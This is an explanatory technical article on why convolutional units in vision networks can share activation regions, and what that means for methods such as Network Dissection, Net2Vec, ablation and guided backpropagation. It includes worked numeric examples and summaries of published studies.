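# Why convolutional units can share activation regions, and how that limits unit-level interpretation of vision networks

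## What an activation region is, and why several units share one

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, common in computer vision, that passes an image through a stack of layers to produce an output such as a class label ("tabby cat"). A convolutional layer has a set of kernels, also called filters, which are small blocks of weights learned in training. The layer slides each kernel over its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the input numbers beneath them and adds up the products. The sums from all positions form a grid called the kernel's feature map, so a layer with 512 kernels outputs 512 feature maps. Each of these output channels is a unit, and each number in a unit's feature map is an activation.

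Researchers studying what a trained network has learned often start with its units, because it seems possible to name what each one detects. They run photographs through the network, mark the part of each photograph where a unit's activations are high, and look for what the marked parts have in common. If the marks keep falling on car wheels, "wheel detector" is a natural label. But several units in the same layer are often active on the same wheel, and one may respond to the round outline while another responds to dark rubber. The marked area shows where a unit responds, but not which visual feature (a property of the image, such as a colour, texture, shape or object part) produced the response.

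### From an image to a region

Take a picture of 8 by 8 pixels, all black (0) except for a white (1) block in rows 3 to 6 and columns 3 to 5. Take a kernel of 2 by 2 weights, all equal to 1, and move it in steps of two pixels, so that it lands on sixteen patches that do not overlap. The size of the step is the stride. At each patch this kernel simply counts white pixels, and its feature map is:

```
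0  0  0  0
0  4  2  0
0  4  2  0
0  0  0  0
```

Each number depends only on one 2-by-2-pixel patch of the picture, called the activation's receptive field.

An analyst maps a unit's activity back to the picture by choosing a threshold and scaling the feature map up to image size. With a threshold of 1, four cells pass. Each cell stands for four pixels, so the activation region is a square of 16 pixels, one column wider than the white block. The match between two areas is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. The region and the block share 12 pixels and cover 16 together, so the IoU is 0.75. Raising the threshold to 3 shrinks the region to 8 pixels, all inside the block, and lowers the IoU to 8/12, or 0.67. The region therefore depends on the analyst's choice of threshold as well as on the network.

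Real pipelines differ from this example in two details. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) upscales with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly, whereas the example copies each cell into a block. It also gives every unit its own threshold, the level that the unit's activations exceed at 0.5% of all positions in a dataset, before matching regions with labelled concepts.

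A second kernel, applied to the same picture, has weights of +1 in its left column and −1 in its right column. It responds where white changes to black from left to right. Its feature map is zero except in the two cells on the block's right-hand border, where it outputs 2. With a threshold of 1, its region is 8 pixels, all of which also lie in the region of the kernel that counts white pixels. Both kernels output 2 in those two cells, the first because half the pixels are white and the second because there is a border. These 8 pixels form a shared region, which is an area of the image that lies in the activation regions of two or more units of one layer.

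### One patch, many kernels

The overlap follows from how a convolutional layer works. Write x for the list of input numbers under the kernel at one grid position, w for the weights of one unit and b for a constant that the unit adds. In most of the networks discussed here the activation is then

a = max(0, w · x + b),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing. The weights and the constant differ from unit to unit, but x is the same for all of them. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat the activations at a position accordingly, as a joint description of one image patch with one number per filter.

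In deep layers that patch is large. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 ⋯ s_(l−1),

where k_l is the kernel width of layer l and the s terms are the strides of the layers before it. Each layer adds its kernel width minus one, and every earlier stride multiplies that addition. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 that interpretability papers still use as a test bed, has thirteen convolutional layers with kernels of 3 by 3. They come in five groups, with a pooling layer after each group that keeps only the largest value in every 2 by 2 window and so halves the grid. Up to the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, the five groups and the four pooling layers between them contribute 5, 10, 28, 56 and 96 pixels. With the initial 1 that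 makes 196, the figure that Yu and colleagues list.

The same layer has a stride of 16 pixels with respect to the image, so a 224 by 224 pixel input produces a grid of only 14 by 14 positions. Scaling the map back up to the size of the image turns each position into a 16 by 16 pixel square. At each position, the layer's 512 units all take their input from the same patch, which is 196 pixels wide. The patches of two horizontally adjacent positions share 180 of their 196 columns. A patch in the middle of the image covers about three quarters of the image's area.

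These widths are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed that the influence of input pixels falls off from the centre of the patch like a bell curve, and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) measured the difference by covering small squares of an image one at a time, at about 5,000 positions per image, and recording how much each cover changed a unit's activation. In the last pooling layer of a scene-recognition network, the theoretical field was 195 pixels wide, while the measured field averaged 72 pixels, with a standard deviation of 20. So two units at one position may depend on somewhat different parts of the patch they share. A region on the upscaled map does not show this difference,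 because both units' activations sit in the same cell.

### Counting the overlaps

The expected amount of sharing grows with the number of units. If the region of each of K units is the 0.5% of positions in a dataset where that unit is most active, a random position lies in 0.005 × K regions on average. This holds however the units are related, because each unit adds 0.005 to the average.

| Units in the layer | For instance | Regions per position, on average | Positions in two or more regions, if units were independent |
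|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | AlexNet, fifth convolutional layer | 1.28 | 37% |
| 512 | VGG-16, conv5_3 | 2.56 | 73% |
| 2,048 | ResNet-50, last stage | 10.24 | over 99.9% |

With more than 200 units, the average number of regions per position exceeds one, so some regions must overlap. In conv5_3, a unit marks about one of the 196 cells per image, so the 512 units together make about 500 marks on those cells.

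The last column is only a reference point, because real units are not independent. Some parts of a photograph are busier than others. If all the activation regions of a layer with 256 units fell within the busiest tenth of positions, each of those positions would lie in 12.8 regions on average, and the rest would lie in none.

The calculation shows that regions must collide somewhere, but not that any two units have regions that coincide across a whole image, let alone across many images. Close agreement between two particular units needs another cause, and there are at least four candidates.

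### Four reasons for a shared region

Different features can occupy the same pixels. In the dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled, a single pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". A unit for black surfaces and a unit for legs should both respond there. Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2021) start from this idea in *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features*. They argue that a local region usually contains colour, texture and shape at once, and that perhaps only one of these drives a given kernel while the others drive its neighbours. A finer grid would not separate such units, but other images might, such as those of a white cat or a black shoe, if the dataset contains them.

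A network may also encode the same feature twice. Han, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *GhostNet*, display feature maps from an early stage of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, and point out three pairs that look like copies of each other. To measure the similarity, they trained small filters to predict one map in each pair from the other. A filter with a single weight, which can only make a map stronger or weaker, left mean squared errors of 0.0040, 0.0250 and 0.0121. A 7 by 7 filter lowered these only to 0.0032, 0.0239 and 0.0110, so rescaling alone did nearly as well. Han and colleagues call the errors extremely small, but they do not report how much the values in the maps vary, so readers cannot work out what share of the variation the filters missed. Three illustrative pairs also cannot show how common duplication is. The paper's main result gives some indirect evidence that it is common,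 because a network that computes part of its feature maps from the others, using operations that need little computation, still classifies well.

Units can also share an activation region because they respond to neighbouring values of one property. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) studied ten units in one layer (3b) of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. All ten respond to curved lines, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and each prefers a particular orientation. As a curve was gradually rotated, each unit's activation peaked around its preferred angle, and as it fell, the next unit's rose. The examples that left one of these units close to zero included curves about 45 degrees from its preference. If the ten preferences were evenly spaced, they would lie 36 degrees apart, and a curve halfway between two of them would be 18 degrees from each, close enough to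 activate both units. (The real spacing has gaps, which a separate family of units for double curves partly accounts for.) Two such units share a region on that curve, although the features they respond to are similar rather than identical.

The number of regions that cover a position depends a good deal on the threshold. Each curve unit has an activation above zero at roughly 10% of positions, so with a threshold of zero these ten units alone would average one region per position.

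Something similar happens with whole objects. In the scene network of Zhou and colleagues, six units in the last pooling layer each detected a particular type of lamp, and nine detected people at different scales or in different activities. The label "lamp" fits all six lamp units, but whether they count as duplicates depends on how finely the person interpreting the network chooses to distinguish lamps.

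The remaining reason is the coarse grid. Two object parts that share no pixels can still fall within the same cell, or close enough that units for both are active in it. Yu and colleagues looked at a cluster of similar car patches in conv5_3 and found that the most active filters were for different parts of a car: windows, a piece of the bonnet, and wheels. These parts can end up under one blurred patch on the upscaled map. A finer map would help in this case, though it would not help with black fur on a leg. Earlier layers have finer grids, but they mostly respond to simpler things such as textures and lines, and an analyst who moves to one of them is studying different units.

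These causes can act together. A unit for wheels and a unit for dark rubber may share an activation region because the rubber is on the wheel, and a unit for bumpers may share it too because the bumper lies in the same cell.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Just as several units can share one region, a single unit can respond to several features. Such a unit is called polysemantic, and its features are often unrelated, say cat faces in some images and car bonnets in others. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) call polysemanticity a major challenge for the field. In principle, either problem can occur without the other. Two units that each respond to only one feature can share a region, as the units for legs and for black do, and a polysemantic unit can be the only one active at its position. When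 both problems occur together, interpretation is harder, because an analyst who has found two units active on one patch must also work out which of its features each unit was responding to.

The most common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units. Each feature then corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activation across many units. For example, a layer with two units (whose values may be negative, for simplicity) can represent three features with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. A later layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the two values by the feature's pattern, summing the products and setting negative results to zero. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are 0. If two are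 present at that strength, their readings drop to 0.5, and if all three are, the patterns cancel and both units output 0. Superposition therefore works well only if features seldom occur together, which is plausible for features such as cat faces and car bonnets.

Superposition would produce both problems at once. The feature with the pattern (−0.5, 0.87) changes both units at the same position, and the first unit changes with all three features. There is some evidence of superposition in InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports curve features, beyond the well-studied family of curve units, that cannot be found by examining one unit at a time. It also finds that at least some units that earlier work could not interpret contribute to interpretable features. Where this happens, there may be no single feature that a unit responds to, which limits every method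 that studies individual units.

### Two kernels on one patch

An example with two inputs illustrates the core of the problem. Suppose a layer receives only the strength of a colour and the strength of an edge at each position, and both equal 1 on one patch. Kernel A has weights (1, 1) for colour and edge, and kernel B has weights (0, 1).

- A outputs 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.
- B outputs 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.

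Unit A responds to colour and edge together, while unit B responds to the edge alone. Yet with any threshold below 1, both are active in the same place, so their activation regions are identical.

The exact activations add little information to the outline of the region. If colour and edge always occur together in an image and with equal strength, A's feature map is B's map doubled, and a filter with a single weight, like the one in *GhostNet*, would predict A from B without error. A third kernel with the weights (1, 0) responds to colour alone, yet on this patch it outputs 1, exactly as B does. Zhuang and colleagues found a real case of this kind in VGG-16, a pair with almost the same feature map on one photograph, which they interpret as responses to two different colours.

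In the example, you can tell from the weights which feature each unit responds to. A kernel in conv5_3 has 4,608 weights (3 by 3 positions times 512 input maps), and they apply to the outputs of earlier units whose features are also uncertain. Researchers have therefore built methods that use labelled images, gradients, altered inputs or changes to the network itself. The test for each method is whether it can show if two units with the same activation region respond to the same feature, and which feature each responds to.

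## Naming units by the regions they cover

In earlier studies, people looked at a unit's activation regions and described what the regions had in common. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates this work. It compares the regions with labeled areas of images and gives the unit the label whose areas match best. The label therefore depends only on where the unit is active.

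### From regions to labels

The comparison requires images with labelled pixels. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"), which has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts. The labels for objects, parts and materials cover outlined areas. Software assigned each pixel one of eleven colour names. Textures and scenes have no outlines, so their labels cover whole images.

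Labelling a unit k takes four steps.

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Scale the maps up and apply the unit's own threshold, which its activations exceed at 0.5% of positions, to get the activation region M_k.
3. For each concept c, take the pixels L_c that carry its label and compute IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|. The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same category as c. For "wheel", which is a part, they run over images in which some part has a label.
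4. Pick the concept with the highest IoU. If the value is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept and takes its name. Otherwise it gets no label.

A unit can pass the cut-off for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues kept only the best match. The cut-off is low enough that a unit passes if its region and a concept's area have 100 pixels each and share only 8, which gives an IoU of 8/192, or 0.042. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of labelled units but not how the networks ranked.

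For concepts that cover many pixels, however, even an IoU of 0.04 can be hard to reach. A unit's regions take up roughly 0.5% of all pixels, so its IoU with a concept that covers a share p of the pixels cannot exceed 0.005/p. If p is above 12.5%, no unit can pass, even one that responds only to that concept. Every pixel is assigned one of eleven colours, so each colour covers about 9% of the pixels on average. For a colour of that size, about three quarters of a unit's region would have to be that colour for the unit to get the label. The method therefore favours concepts that cover a small area, and will often label a unit with an object or a part rather than the colour of its surface.

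The name a unit receives can depend on the activation threshold. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the share of positions above the threshold from 0.25% to 4%. With larger shares, more units received the names of colours and textures. At the usual 0.5%, one unit was selective for paintings and another for horses, but with a looser threshold the best match for both was "brown".

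### Units that share a name

A results page from the project, MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, gives the counts for the fifth convolutional layer of one network. Of the layer's 256 units, 99 received a label and 157 did not. The labelled units have only 61 different names, so between 39 and 76 of them have the same name as at least one other unit, depending on how the names are distributed.

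In larger networks, more units match the same concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critical review, notes in discussing Network Dissection that up to 37 units of a ResNet match "airplane", while only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit.

Bau and colleagues also widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, from 256 units to 768, which produced many more labelled units and more distinct concepts. Widening it to 1,024 and 2,048 units hardly increased the number of distinct concepts, so most of the extra units must have repeated an existing name or gone without one. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached the limit of what it can separate, or that recognising scenes may not require more concepts. Broden's vocabulary could also be a limit. Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit may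 respond to something more specific than any Broden label, such as the leg of a wooden stool.

Two units with the same name may be duplicates, or they may respond to different varieties of an object, as the lamp units in the previous section do, or to different features of the same object. The counts do not show which is the case.

### Equal regions, equal labels

The only information about a unit in the IoU formula is its region M_k. If two units have the same regions throughout the dataset, they get the same score for every concept and therefore the same label, even if different features activate them.

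Suppose one unit responds to the round outline of a wheel and another to the rubber of the tyre. In a small dataset of car photographs, both have the same regions, 1,000 pixels in total. The scores for three concepts might be:

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Pixels shared with the regions | IoU for the outline unit | IoU for the rubber unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 1,200 | 800 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
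| black | 3,000 | 900 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| car | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Both units are labeled wheel detectors, each with a score of 0.57. The label describes the outline unit reasonably well, but the rubber unit responds to rubber, which happened to appear on wheels.

If we add photographs of rubber boots, the outline unit does not respond to them. The rubber unit still has 1,000 pixels, because its threshold adjusts, but 250 of them are now on boots and only 600 on labelled wheels. Its IoU for "wheel" falls to 600/1,600, or 0.38. Its label stays the same unless some other concept scores higher. The lower score shows that something is different, but a unit that traced wheels less accurately could have the same score. If nobody had labelled any part in the boot photographs, they would be left out of the sum for "wheel", and the score would be 600/1,350, or 0.44.

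Network Dissection can therefore separate two such units only if the dataset contains enough images in which their features occur apart and the vocabulary has a better name for one of them. Broden is reasonably well suited to separating colours from objects, because every pixel has a colour label. It is poorly suited to separating textures from objects, because all the texture labels come from the Describable Textures Dataset and the object labels come from other sources, so a unit's scores for "chequered" and "window" are based on different photographs.

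In one layer of AlexNet, the method labelled a unit "chequered", while people who looked at its regions wrote "windows". The regions fit both descriptions, so they do not show whether the unit activates only for windows or for any grid of light and dark squares.

### Checks on the labels

Bau and colleagues had people rate the labels for AlexNet units that earlier raters had found interpretable. For each unit, the raters saw 15 images with highlighted patches and decided whether a given phrase described most of them. In the fifth convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of the descriptions that other people had written. Zhou and colleagues' breakdown shows that the labels were weak for textures, where shared regions are hardest to interpret. Raters accepted 75% of object labels but only 39% of texture labels, compared with 96% of human descriptions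 for the same texture units. There were only 23 texture units, so their percentages are rough.

Such ratings cannot reveal the problem with the rubber unit, because the raters see the same patches that the method used, and "wheel" describes those patches well.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues took a network trained to recognise objects, continued its training on scenes, and tracked the labels of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. The labels of 117 units changed. The researchers judged that the old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 of these units, a similar texture in 31 and a similar colour in 18. In only 13 were they similar types of object, and in 8 they had nothing obvious in common. One unit changed from white dogs to waterfalls. Its weights changed during the training, so the new label doesn't prove what the unit responded to before. Still, the most likely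 link between the two is whiteness, which the label "dog" doesn't convey.

The colour labels have better support. Bau and colleagues dissected a network that learned to add colour to grey images. The network never receives colour as input, so its units can't respond to colour, and Network Dissection found almost no colour units in it. A method that assigned colour names by accident would probably have found more.

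### Rotating the units' axes

All of this assumes that single units are the right thing to name. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer outputs 256 numbers at each position, one per unit. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and other sets of axes would describe the same point equally well. For example, if two units output a and b, rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. This loses no information, since a later layer can rotate the axes back.

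To test whether concepts lie along most directions in this space, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 axes and dissected each new axis as if it were a unit. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%, whereas it would have stayed about the same if concepts lay along most directions. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a clear drop in both.

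They also retrained the later layers to check that the rotated version was still useful to the network. Scene recognition accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated outputs and 51.9% with the original ones.

So the units' own axes are easier to interpret than random directions. But the experiment does not show that each unit responds to one feature. Each rotated axis is a random mixture of all 256 units, and most such mixtures could be hard to interpret even if some carefully chosen combinations were easier to interpret than single units. The experiment also cannot distinguish two units that share their regions, because it counts matches between regions and concepts, and both units have the same matches.

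### Switching units off

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, reused the method and added a test of what units do. They replaced Broden's labels with those of a segmentation network, a model that labels pixels, and raised the share of positions above the threshold to 1%. In the conv5_3 layer of a VGG-16 that classifies scenes, they found units for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several of these 93 concepts matched more than one of the layer's 512 units.

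They then forced units to output zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still distinguish each of the 365 scene classes from all the others. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on this task. For ski resorts, the four most important units were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from conv5_3 | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
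|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes behaved the same way. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. The results also help explain an earlier finding, cited in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that removing units selective for one class lowered overall accuracy no more than removing other units. Lower accuracy on a few classes barely changes the average over all 365.

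Switching off a unit gives a list of 365 changes in accuracy, which can distinguish it from another unit with the same regions. The main experiments did not compare such pairs, so this is an extrapolation, but a small example shows how it would work. Suppose a later layer computes its evidence for "car" as 3a + 0.1b, where a is the output of the outline unit and b is the output of the rubber unit. If both equal 2 on one photograph, switching off the outline unit lowers the evidence by 6, and switching off the rubber unit lowers it by 0.2.

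But the results would be the same if both units responded to the outline and the later layer gave more weight to one of them. Two units can therefore have different effects on the network even if they respond to the same feature. Small effects are also ambiguous, because the network may perform about as well without one unit if it still has a duplicate, so an experimenter would also have to switch off both at once.

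In a network that generates images, a unit's effect is visible in the picture. Bau and colleagues applied their method to a generator of church scenes and switched off the 20 units whose regions best matched trees. Across 10,000 images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, while buildings stayed the same. Because they switched the units off as a group, the result describes the units' combined effect. In principle, switching off just one of two tree units could show whether the leaves lose their colour or their shape.

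### Do people recognise what the units respond to?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, disputed that units should be called object detectors. Their main experiment with human judges used optimised inputs, which are images that an algorithm adjusts until they strongly activate a chosen unit. An image generator kept the images fairly realistic. For each AlexNet unit they tested, they arranged 100 of these images in a panel. Five or six people looked at each panel, decided whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. A shared colour, shape or texture did not count.

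| Layer of AlexNet | Share of "yes" answers | Units for which at least 80% answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| First fully connected layer | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% |

In the convolutional layer, 4.3% is about 11 of 256 units. But in the human check of Network Dissection, people had found valid descriptions for 194 units in the same layer of AlexNet.

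The two figures conflict less than they appear to. The earlier raters saw real photographs and could accept any kind of description. Of the 194 units, 43 had descriptions of colours, textures or materials, which Gale and colleagues excluded. One network had learned to classify scenes and the other objects. The test also seems to miss a good deal, since only 59.3% of the units in the output layer passed, even though each stands for one known category. If the panels failed to convey the remaining categories, the 4.3% is probably too low as well, though hardly by enough to close the gap.

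Their other evidence shows that the images that activate a unit most can make it look more selective than it is. In one of AlexNet's fully connected layers, they found a unit for which 59 of the 60 most activating photographs showed monarch butterflies, so anyone who looked only at those 60 would call it a butterfly detector. But the dataset has 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so more than 95% of them activated the unit less strongly, and 72 did not activate it at all.

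Gale and colleagues also examined three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus", each from a different network. For each unit, fewer than three quarters of the 60 most activating photographs were of buses, and for at least one unit, none were.

Bau and colleagues report a more favourable case. A threshold on the activation of one airplane unit distinguished airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its success rates on airplanes and on everything else. These results are compatible. A unit that passes its threshold on 86% of airplanes and 14% of other images would have a balanced accuracy of 86%. But only 2 of the 1,000 categories in the test are airplanes, so if all the categories were the same size, about 99% of the images above the threshold would show something else. Such a unit carries information about airplanes, but it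 must respond to some feature that many other things share. Zhou and colleagues show one such unit, which fires on white ellipsoids as well as on jets.

### Several units for one concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, gave up the assumption that a concept has a unit to itself. For each concept they trained a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer, to predict which pixels carry the concept's label. The prediction starts from the thresholded feature maps. At each position, the method adds up the weights of all the units above their thresholds,

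z = Σ w_k · [a_k > T_k],

where the bracket is 1 if unit k is above its threshold T_k and 0 if not. The position counts as part of the concept if z is greater than zero. The list of weights is the concept's vector.

A combination of units can be more precise than any unit in it. Suppose the vector for "wheel" has a weight of 0.8 for the outline unit, 0.5 for the rubber unit and −0.6 for a unit that responds to boots. On a wheel, the sum is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so the combination marks the position as a wheel. On a rubber boot, the sum is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the combination leaves the position out, whereas the rubber unit alone would mark both objects.

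Fong and Vedaldi chose the best single unit for each concept on one set of Broden images and compared it with the learned combination of units on another set. Combinations performed better on average in every layer of AlexNet. In the fifth convolutional layer, they did at least as well as the best unit for 75.7% of concepts. Most of the concepts for which they did worse had few training examples or very small objects. For colours, combinations performed up to four times better than single units.

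To find out how many units a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the units with the largest weights and trained again. The combination outlined materials and parts most accurately with 8 units, objects with 16, and colours with 128, which is half of the layer. These numbers depend partly on the training procedure. Adding more units made the results worse for materials and parts, which they attribute to unstable training. When the task was only to detect whether a concept appeared anywhere in the image, performance levelled off at around 50 units for most categories and about 15 for scenes.

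The threshold also partly explains why colours need so many units. An average colour covers about 9% of Broden's pixels, and each unit's region covers 0.5%, so covering the colour completely would take at least 18 units, even if their regions never overlapped and contained only that colour. The high number is therefore weak evidence that the network spreads its representation of a colour across many units.

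Several concepts can also share one unit. When Fong and Vedaldi matched each concept to its best unit, about 15% of the units in the first layer were the best match for 20 or more concepts. One unit in the fifth layer outlined the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, but Network Dissection would give it a single name.

Concept vectors can be compared, which is hard to do with labels. Fong and Vedaldi used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Dog" was close to "cat" (0.81), and "wheel" was closest to "bicycle" (0.86). The second result suggests that the units that outline wheels are largely the ones that outline bicycles, so a combination of units may be ambiguous in the same way as the individual units. Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted vectors. "Grass" minus "green" plus "blue" was closest to "sky", but the similarity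 was only 0.17, an angle of about 80 degrees.

A concept vector gives less information about individual units. If two units always exceed their thresholds at the same positions, their brackets in the formula are always equal, and only the sum of their weights affects the result. Weights of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 1.6 and −1 all give the same result. Training doesn't determine how the sum is divided, because it adjusts both weights by the same amount at every step and leaves their difference at its initial value. The vector may therefore describe "wheel" very well without showing which unit responds to the wheel's outline and which to the rubber.

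In less extreme cases, the weights are somewhat related to individual units. For 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, units with a higher individual IoU tended to have larger positive weights. But IoU, too, measures where a unit is active, so this correlation isn't evidence of what activates the unit.

### Labels in current research

The experiments above used networks from the 2010s, but researchers still name units automatically, with different tools. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a system that labels units using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a phrase's meaning. The phrases follow templates such as "an image of a close-up of" a concept. The system can then group the labels into broader categories. In the last layer of a version of ResNet-50, 146 units fell under "dog", 34 under "insect", 32 under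 "food" and 31 under "bird". The units under "dog" may have more specific names, so they are not necessarily duplicates, but an analyst can't tell them apart by the category name alone.

Tests of such labels now cover more than single channels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which sets out a common framework for these tests, defines a unit as any single number that a network computes from its input. This includes weighted combinations of channels, like those in Net2Vec, and the features that a sparse autoencoder learns. One test can therefore apply to all of them, but any score that depends only on a unit's outputs for a fixed set of images will still be the same for two units with identical outputs on those images.

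## Tracing activations back to pixels with deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two units with the same feature map usually have different weights. Scores based on regions or outputs don't use those weights, but an analyst can use them by working backwards through the network from one activation, giving each pixel a number for its contribution to that activation. In the two-input example with colour and edge, this would return each kernel's weights and answer the question. But in a deep network, the result depends on how the method handles each of the many layers between the unit and the image.

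### Three ways back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced the best-known procedure, deconvolution. It has four steps.

1. Run a photograph through the network. In every max-pooling window, record which position held the largest value. These records are the switches.
2. Keep the activation of interest and set all others in its layer to zero.
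3. Move down one layer at a time. At a pooling layer, put each value back at the position that the switch recorded. At a rectified linear unit, or ReLU (the step that replaces negative numbers with zero), set negative values to zero. At a convolution, apply the same kernels flipped horizontally and vertically, which spreads each value over the inputs in proportion to the weights.
4. Display the values that arrive at the pixels.

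The gradient measures how much the activation would change if a pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that computing it takes the same steps as deconvolution through convolutions and pooling, and differs only at the ReLU. The gradient computation passes the signal back where the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, whereas deconvolution passes it back where the signal itself is positive, regardless of that input.

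*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which passes a signal back through a ReLU only where both the forward input and the backward signal are positive. The second condition blocks negative signals, which come from lower units that reduce the activation under study. The paper tested the method on a network without max-pooling, which therefore had no switches for deconvolution to use. Deconvolution produced no recognisable structure for the network's higher layers, while guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures.

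Suppose unit U takes its input from four lower units. Their values before the ReLU are 2, −1, 3 and −4, so they output 2, 0, 3 and 0. U's weights for them are 3, 2, −1 and −2, so its activation is 3 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 3. If the backward signal starts at 1 at U, the values that reach the four ReLUs equal U's weights.

| | Lower unit 1 | Lower unit 2 | Lower unit 3 | Lower unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
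| Value before the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Signal arriving from U | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Passed on by the plain gradient | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Passed on by deconvolution | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Another unit, V, has the weights 1.5, 0, 0 and 0. Its activation is also 3, but lower unit 3 suppresses U and has no effect on V. The plain gradient shows this difference as the −1 in U's row. Guided backpropagation removes the −1 and passes on 3, 0, 0, 0 for U and 1.5, 0, 0, 0 for V. The resulting pictures look the same once both have been rescaled for display. Deconvolution still gives different results for the two units, but only because of lower unit 2, which was inactive on this image.

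The traced pictures can look very informative. Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest activations of each unit in a sample. For one fifth-layer unit, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the traced pictures all showed grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also checked some pictures by sliding a grey square over the photograph. Activity in the unit's feature map dropped strongly when the square covered the part that appeared in the picture, which confirms the location of what the unit responded to. But the square removes colour, texture and shape together, so any of them could have driven the unit. And since each unit appears with its own nine photographs, readers cannot see whether another unit active at the same place would have given the same picture.

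### Changing only the selected unit

Mahendran and Vedaldi made that comparison in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). They point out that a traced picture depends on both the selector, which specifies the activation to trace, and the information stored during the forward pass. That information consists of the switches and, for methods that use them, the ReLU masks, which record whether each value was positive. Analysts normally choose a photograph that strongly activates the unit, so the stored information already reflects the unit before tracing begins. A dog's face might appear in the picture because the unit responds to dogs' faces, or just because the photograph shows one.

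To separate the two, they ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept the stored information fixed. They then traced back from the centre of the image with three selectors:

- the most active unit;
- another unit, picked at random from those that gave a picture that was not blank;
- a random mixture of all the units, with no negative weights.

They did this for deconvolution, the plain gradient and DeSaliNet, a combined method with the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. They started from either the last pooling layer (pool5) or the layer of class scores (fc8).

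The picture barely changed with the selector under any of the three methods, least of all in the deeper layer. It should have changed if it described the unit. The pool5 comparison is close to the problem of shared regions because the units sit at the same place in the grid, and tracing them back to the pixels hardly separated them. But Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the pictures by eye and gave no measure of how much they differed.

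How much of the image a traced picture covers is also a poor guide to the unit. Pictures traced from fc8 cover more of the image than those from pool5, but Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute this to receptive field size, which depends on the architecture and not on what the network has learned. They confirmed this by tracing back through VGG-16 with random weights.

### Why the stored information dominates

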